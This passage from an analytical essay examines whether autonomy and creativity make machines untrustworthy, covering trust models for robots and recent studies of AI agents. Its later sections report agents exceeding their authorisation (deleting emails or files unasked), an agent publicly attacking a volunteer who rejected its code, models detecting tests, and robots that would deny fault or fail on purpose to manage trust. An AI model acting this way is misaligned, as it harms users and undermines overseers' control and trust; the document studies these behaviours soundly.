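Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's research group, the RAIR Lab, lists no later publication up to 2022 whose title restates the theorem. The group kept working on the remedy, with papers on ethical operating systems, virtuous machines and ethical decisions under uncertainty.

The remedy proposed in the 2018 chapter is hard to combine with the theorem. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu suggest giving machines binding obligations, such as never to violate people's desires in certain circumstances. This would reassure an ideal observer only if the observer could prove that the machine would comply. But that proof would give the observer a rational basis for trust, so TRANS would no longer apply to anything the obligation covered. For example, if an assistant provably never spends more than €1,200, the observer could trust it with the budget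 for a trip to Lyon, however surprising its choice of route.

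## Can findings about people justify a trust rule for machines?

Findings about people are good evidence of how much people will trust a machine, but poor evidence of whether the machine is trustworthy. The autonomy-creativity principle is about trustworthiness, so it needs evidence of how machines behave. Researchers have recently begun to collect this evidence by giving AI agents more or less freedom and recording what they do.

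Formal trust rules do at least three different jobs:

- A verdict is a rule about whether a machine deserves trust. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's theorem is a verdict on every autonomous and creative machine.
- A forecast predicts how far a person will trust a machine.
- A machine's own trust rule determines whom it trusts, such as which users it believes.

Suppose a survey finds that 70 per cent of managers would take the company card away after the Lyon trip. That is nearly enough to predict how managers will react, but whether they would be right depends on whether the assistant would misuse the card, and the survey provides little evidence about that. Now suppose the assistant is software, and a manager tells it that the director has approved a bigger budget. To decide whether to believe this, the assistant needs to know how often managers say such things falsely, not what managers think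 of assistants.

### From suspicion to a verdict

Getting from "people distrust autonomous, creative agents" to "such machines are untrustworthy" takes at least five premises:

1. People commonly judge autonomous, creative agents to be untrustworthy.
2. This judgement tracks how such agents actually behave.
3. Psychologists and the theorem mean the same thing by "autonomous" and "creative".
4. What holds of humans also holds of machines.
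5. A tendency can be stated as a general rule.

Someone who starts from Ariely's research can replace the first two premises with the claim that creative people really are less honest. The link between creativity and dishonesty is weak at best, and the argument still needs the other three premises.

There is some support for the idea that people commonly distrust machines they see as autonomous and creative. People become slightly more worried about AI after reading about an autonomous machine, though their trust in that particular machine usually stays about the same. The word "creative" can also imply dishonesty, as in "creative accounting". But nobody seems to have tested how people react to autonomy and creativity together.

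**Does it track conduct?** A widely shared suspicion is some evidence, even if it is only loosely connected to the truth. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 per cent of a certain kind of machine would misuse a company card, and that a typical person suspects 60 per cent of those machines and 50 per cent of the others. The odds of misuse start at 1 to 4, and each suspicion multiplies them by 60/50, or 1.2. One person's suspicion therefore raises the chance of misuse from 20 to 23 per cent. If ten people reach the same suspicion independently, the odds become

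0.25 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 1.55

which is a chance of 61 per cent. But if all ten got the idea from the same film, they count as one person, and the chance is still 23 per cent. A survey about machines that hardly anyone has used is probably closer to the film.

The best argument for this premise is that people can learn from experience. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which participants who found out the right answers partly adjusted their reliance on a language model's advice to match how reliable it was. Their reliance on bad advice fell to around chance only when they were already very confident of their own answer and the feedback showed that the model was consistently unhelpful. They didn't adjust in the same way to advice from other people, relying about as much on human advisers of mixed quality as on helpful ones. This is a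 problem for an argument that starts from how people judge each other.

In many of the experiments on perceived autonomy, people read a short description and never found out how the machine performed. Everett and colleagues note that first impressions of character can depend on things as irrelevant as attractiveness.

Suspicion can also be sensible even when it is usually mistaken. If a good outcome gains a manager €100 and a bad one costs €900, relying on an assistant pays on average only when the chance of a good outcome is above 90 per cent. A manager who puts the chance at 85 per cent should therefore refuse. If that estimate is right, most of the assistants refused for this reason would have done well.

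Ordinary people think of an autonomous agent as one that chooses its own actions, whereas the theorem requires a choice that only an oracle could work out. The two ideas may share a central feature, since in both cases outsiders can't predict the agent's next move from its instructions. If this unpredictability is what makes people wary, the difference in definitions matters less.

Creativity is harder to match to the evidence. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu write that storytelling, the kind of creativity Ariely discusses, includes a simpler kind, surprising people. They chose the simpler kind so that the theorem would cover more agents, but this means the evidence is about a smaller share of them. Even if all storytellers surprise people and most storytellers are dishonest, most people who surprise others could be honest.

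Findings about humans might carry over to language models, which learn from human writing. Because that writing contains many excuses, the models may well produce excuses too. *TrustMI* (2026) describes AI assistants as simulating patterns of human conversation, including decisions about whether to rely on another speaker.

However, Ariely's explanation of cheating is that people want to profit from it and still think well of themselves. A machine with no desire to think well of itself would not need an excuse for cheating. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also intend their theorem to apply however a machine is built. But a tendency inherited from human writing would affect only machines trained on that writing, and not a logic program such as their own ShadowProver.

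Rough rules based on tendencies are common and often reasonable. For example, an insurer that knows little about drivers except their age can charge young drivers more, although many of them drive well. A formal rule can also allow exceptions, and TRANS already makes one for observers who have another rational basis for trust.

But the principle is about a fully informed observer, and a tendency is useful to someone who knows little about an agent except which group it belongs to. An insurer who knew how a driver would behave next year would have no reason to ask the driver's age. Similarly, an observer who knows what the Lyon assistant believes, wants and intends has little reason to ask whether creative agents in general are honest.

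Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). This figure limits how much the psychological argument can add. It doesn't estimate how likely the conclusion is, because autonomous and creative machines could still be untrustworthy for some other reason.

### Making a principle plausible

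Bringsjord and Govindarajulu could reply that they never used this argument. They present the findings about people as making the principle plausible, and their proof contains no psychological results. This is a fair defence of the proof, just as a chemist's experiment can be sound even if the idea for it came from a dream.

But if psychology only suggested the idea, the theorem depends on its proof alone, which has serious gaps. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also use psychology as support. When they imagine sceptics calling their work ad hoc, they answer that both the principle and the theorem are "rooted in the human psyche".

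They are more careful in a note, where they say that the experiments establish only that many or most subjects use their freedom and creativity to lie routinely. This finding is about people in general, and without a comparison group of people who have less freedom or creativity, it can't show that either quality causes the lying.

Findings about people have one legitimate use in judging a machine, which is to establish what counts as a breach. For example, whether the assistant showed a lack of integrity by hiring the minibus depends partly on what managers mean by an approved list, which a survey could find out. If nearly all of them regard the list as a default that lapses during a strike, there was no breach. However, only the assistant's record can show how often it commits breaches.

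### A robot that forecasts trust

In another note, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu suggest building "trust-aware" machines that would stay creative while trying to keep people's trust. Roboticists have built robots that track trust, but for a different purpose. The robot in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) estimates how much its human partner trusts it and plans accordingly.

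The robot and a person clear a table holding three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Whenever the robot reaches for something, the person can let it continue or step in and pick up the object instead. The team scores points as follows:

| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

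The model represents trust as a number from 1 to 7, which changes after each move:

new trust = *α* × old trust + *β* + random noise

The values of *α* and *β* depend on what just happened, for example whether the robot moved the can successfully or dropped it. Trust then determines *b*, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with the object it is reaching for:

*b* = *S*(*γ* × trust + *η*)

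Here *γ* and *η* differ between objects, and *S*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Finally, the chance that the person lets the robot continue is

*P* = *S*(*b* × points for success + (1 − *b*) × points for failure)

For the glass, the expression in brackets is 3*b* − 9(1 − *b*), which is zero when *b* is 0.75. At that point the person is equally likely to step in or not. The next table shows the formula's results for a doubtful person and a confident one, using illustrative values of *b*.

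| Person's estimate of success | Lets robot take bottle | Lets robot take can | Lets robot take glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

The robot isn't told how much the person trusts it, so it has to infer this from what the person does. Suppose it starts with equal odds that the person is doubtful or confident. If the person lets it take a bottle, the chance that they are confident rises only from 50 to 52 per cent, because doubtful people usually allow that too. If they let it take the glass, the chance rises to 86 per cent. Planning problems in which something important is hidden like this are called partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. The solution is a plan that accounts for the points each move earns, what the move will reveal about the person and how it will affect their trust.

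Chen and colleagues estimated the model's numbers from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust after each move. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell furthest among people who had trusted the robot most.

Including trust made the model only slightly better at explaining when people stepped in. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit on which higher is better, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without it. The version with trust has at least three more adjustable parameters. If both scores come from the data used to fit the models, a standard penalty for those extra parameters cancels nearly all of the gain.

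Better evidence comes from testing a robot that uses the model. Chen and colleagues compared this trust-aware robot with one that ignored trust and went for the most valuable objects first, in an online experiment with 201 people and a laboratory experiment with 20. The trust-aware robot moved the bottles first and left the glass until last. Neither robot ever failed. Online, people with the trust-aware robot stepped in 54 per cent less often for the can and 31 per cent less often for the glass. In the laboratory, the reductions were 100 and 71 per cent. Teams with the trust-aware robot also scored more points. The published test statistics correspond to a *d* of about 0.39 online and 1.5 in the laboratory, although the laboratory figure is based on two groups of ten people.

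Changes in average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. The trust-aware robot may have done better mainly because it saved its riskiest move for when people were most willing to allow it.

Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that drops the glass nine times out of ten. Letting it try is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the person ought to step in. The best plan they found begins with the can, which helps reveal how much the person trusts the robot. If the person lets it continue, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles so that the person won't trust it with the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a plan that aimed to maximise trust. No people took part in this comparison, but it shows a problem with building machines to sustain trust, because people are worse off trusting a clumsy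 robot than keeping an eye on it.

Neither autonomy nor creativity appears in this model. Chen and colleagues assume that people won't expect the robot to deceive them, and that trust therefore depends mainly on its perceived ability. Creativity might still affect the trust scores, because one of the four questions used to measure trust is about how far people can predict the robot's behaviour from moment to moment. A robot that cleared the table very well, but in an order nobody expected, could score lower.

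Researchers who wanted to include autonomy could add a term to the first equation:

new trust = *α* × old trust + *β* + *δ* × perceived autonomy + random noise

They would then estimate *δ* from people's ratings, and it could be negative, positive or zero. Psychological findings are the right data here even when people are mistaken. If people distrust autonomous robots for no good reason, the model should include that distrust, because a robot that ignores it will make bad plans.

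### Predicting trust that people shouldn't have

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) treats trust more simply, as either high or low. Participants played hospital workers who could send a robot to deliver medicine by itself or steer it by remote control. The robot succeeded on 75 per cent of its solo trips. After each failure, it gave an explanation, apologised and promised to do better, or denied that it was at fault.

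The researchers estimated from people's choices how likely they were to be in each state. With high trust, people sent the robot alone on all of the simple deliveries and 91 per cent of the complex ones. With low trust, the figures were 51 and 46 per cent. The model's estimates also rose with participants' own trust ratings, which is some evidence that the hidden state is trust.

Each successful delivery had a 21 per cent chance of turning low trust into high trust, so a doubtful person needed about five successes on average. The table shows the estimated effect of each message after a failure.

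| Robot's message | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Denial | 88% | 0% |

These percentages are rough because the analysis covers only 16 people with 60 deliveries each. Even if they had always sent the robot alone, each message would have appeared after only about 60 failures.

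Denial did most to preserve high trust. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against using it when the robot is at fault, but they base that advice on ethics, not on the model. A robot that used the model only to keep trust high would choose denial whether or not the denial was true.

The scoring shows another gap between predicted and deserved trust. A successful solo delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot by hand earned 30. A solo trip was worth 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average, well below the 30 points for steering. To maximise delivery points, people should have sent the robot alone only if it succeeded more than 87 per cent of the time. They may have found steering tedious enough to give up the points. Even so, people in the model's "high trust" state nearly always chose the option with the lower average score.

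Mangalindan and colleagues have not yet used this model for planning, but *When To Seek Help* (2024) describes a related robot that uses an estimate of human trust to decide when to ask for help. Other researchers are looking for signs of trust that don't require questionnaires. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) describes a model trained to predict which robot movements people would prefer to trust, based on how they behaved during a shared chemistry task.

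*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes that robots monitor trust and keep it sufficient for the job rather than as high as possible. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, go further and argue that designers should aim for appropriate use instead of trust itself. They cite research in which information about a system's performance raised people's reported trust without a corresponding change in their behaviour.

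### How a machine decides whom to trust

Machines that deal with many people or programs need a way to decide which to rely on. According to *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026), computational models that follow Marsh's 1994 work typically calculate trust from past behaviour, performance or reputation. Castelfranchi and Falcone's approach instead represents what the truster believes about the trustee's abilities and intentions.

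A very simple rule based on past behaviour (an illustration, not Marsh's own formula) is

trust = (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

A complete stranger gets a trust score of 0.5. A booking agent that has done 18 out of 20 jobs well gets 19/22, or 0.86. The added 1 and 2 set the starting score before there is any evidence, and findings about people could inform that score. If creative people were slightly less honest than others, a machine might start a creative stranger at 0.45 by adding 0.9 instead of 1. After the same 20 jobs, the score would be 18.9/22, which still rounds to 0.86. Adjusting the starting score would also require findings about how creative people behave, not how others see them, and neither kind would help a machine judge another machine.

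Language models don't come with an explicit formula for trust, so researchers try to infer their assumptions. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) adapts the trust game to estimate a model's prior for trustworthiness, meaning its starting assumption about how far others will reciprocate trust. The researchers look for the model whose assumptions are most like people's, because that model might be able to stand in for human participants. A humanlike prior is useful for that purpose, but as a guide to whom to trust it is only as good as people's own expectations.

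*TrustMI* examines whether an AI assistant trusts its user in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's sense, which is being willing to be vulnerable to them. An assistant makes itself vulnerable when it acts on a claim it can't check, such as a user's claim to be a doctor. Believing more of these claims helps more honest users but also makes the assistant easier for liars to exploit. The right balance depends on how often users lie and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

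### Watching what machines do

An experiment on machines would provide direct evidence about whether the trust rule is justified. Researchers would give the same AI model the same tasks, randomly vary how much latitude it has, and record whether it stays within what the user asked for. They would have to define overstepping the same way throughout, or a model with more latitude would seem better behaved only because less was forbidden.

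*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. The researchers, mostly working at the UK AI Security Institute, ran 23 language models through 11 simulated workplace scenarios, more than 600,000 times in all. In each scenario, the model could do something its users wouldn't want, such as failing to send an email they had asked for. The researchers varied 12 features of the situation independently of one another. One was an instruction about independence, whose five versions ranged from telling the model to act without waiting for people to telling it to defer to them in difficult situations.

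This instruction had one of the largest effects of the 12, among both weaker and stronger models. Greater independence generally meant more unwanted behaviour.

Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, this is good evidence that latitude can change how a machine behaves, but it doesn't show how often machines misbehave in ordinary use. The first versions of the scenarios typically produced no unwanted behaviour, so the researchers changed them until some appeared. Some models also seemed to detect that they were being tested. And a model told to solve problems by itself may be following that instruction when it oversteps, in which case the fault lies partly with whoever wrote the instruction.

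In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that write and manage software. Each task was harmless but gave the agent a chance to do too much. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing rubbish and the only copy of some important passwords. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest.

In 76 scenarios, the researchers compared prompts that stated what the agent could do with otherwise identical prompts that did not. Leaving out the statement raised the share of runs in which the agent went too far from 0 to 17.1 per cent for one model, and from 3.9 to 21.1 and 15.8 per cent for two others. In the main set of 500 scenarios, where the prompts and tasks also differed in several other ways, the effect for the first model was only 2.6 percentage points. Leaving limits unstated can clearly matter in some tasks, but the larger figures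 come from a small, hand-picked set.

The same three models also ran inside four products, which supply the tools an agent uses and control when it must ask permission. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent went too far.

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
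| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands asks permission before continuing, while the other three products are more permissive. One model overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. It would be strange to call that model trustworthy or untrustworthy without mentioning the product it was running in. OpenHands also had the highest completion rate, at 74.8 per cent against 69.9 per cent for Claude Code, so asking didn't seem to prevent the agents from finishing their work. The products differ in other ways, so asking permission may not explain the whole gap in overstepping.

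In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents ask for permission without being told to. They built 286 tasks from real cases in which an agent did something its user hadn't authorised. In a typical example, the user asks which emails to delete, and the agent deletes some. Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, attempted every task in three software frameworks. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs.

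The rate was 14.0 per cent when the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6 per cent when it didn't. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, framework, effort level and task type. But the agents chose when to ask, so this is a correlation. An agent that notices a limit is more likely both to ask about it and to respect it, so making a less observant agent ask more questions might not help.

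In this study, agents exceeded their authority about as often with high reasoning effort (19.1 per cent) as with low (19.3 per cent), and how often a configuration did so was unrelated to how often it completed its tasks. These results support Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's separation of ability from integrity. People who trust an AI agent because it completes its tasks are relying on a poor guide to whether it will stay within its limits.

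Real incidents suggest why latitude might matter. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) argues that more autonomous agents make more decisions, and so have more chances to go beyond a request. For instance, after a volunteer rejected a coding agent's contribution to a software project, the agent looked up information about him and published a post attacking him. A collection of incidents can't show how common this is, because nobody counts the times an agent is rejected and doesn't retaliate.

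None of this tests creativity. Järviniemi and colleagues did include an instruction labelled "encourage creativity", which tells the model not to feel constrained by common expectations or norms. But they treated it as the opposite of a warning against misbehaviour, so it is closer to permission to ignore norms than to a request for new and useful ideas. Their statistical model also adds up the separate effects of the 12 features, so it cannot show whether independence and creativity are worse together than those effects would suggest.

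They varied the two instructions independently and have published their transcripts, so another researcher could check for such an effect. A better test would ask for original solutions without suggesting that norms don't matter. The Lyon assistant could be software that is given either a fixed list of carriers or a free choice, and told to find either a standard route or an ingenious one. For each trip, the researchers would record whether everyone arrived, whether the assistant spent money or made commitments without authorisation, and whether it reported what it had done.

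Such experiments are much easier to run on machines than on people. An experiment needs about 390 independent runs in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 14.0 and 21.6 per cent. The runs should cover many different trips, because booking the same journey to Lyon 390 times would test little more than one decision.
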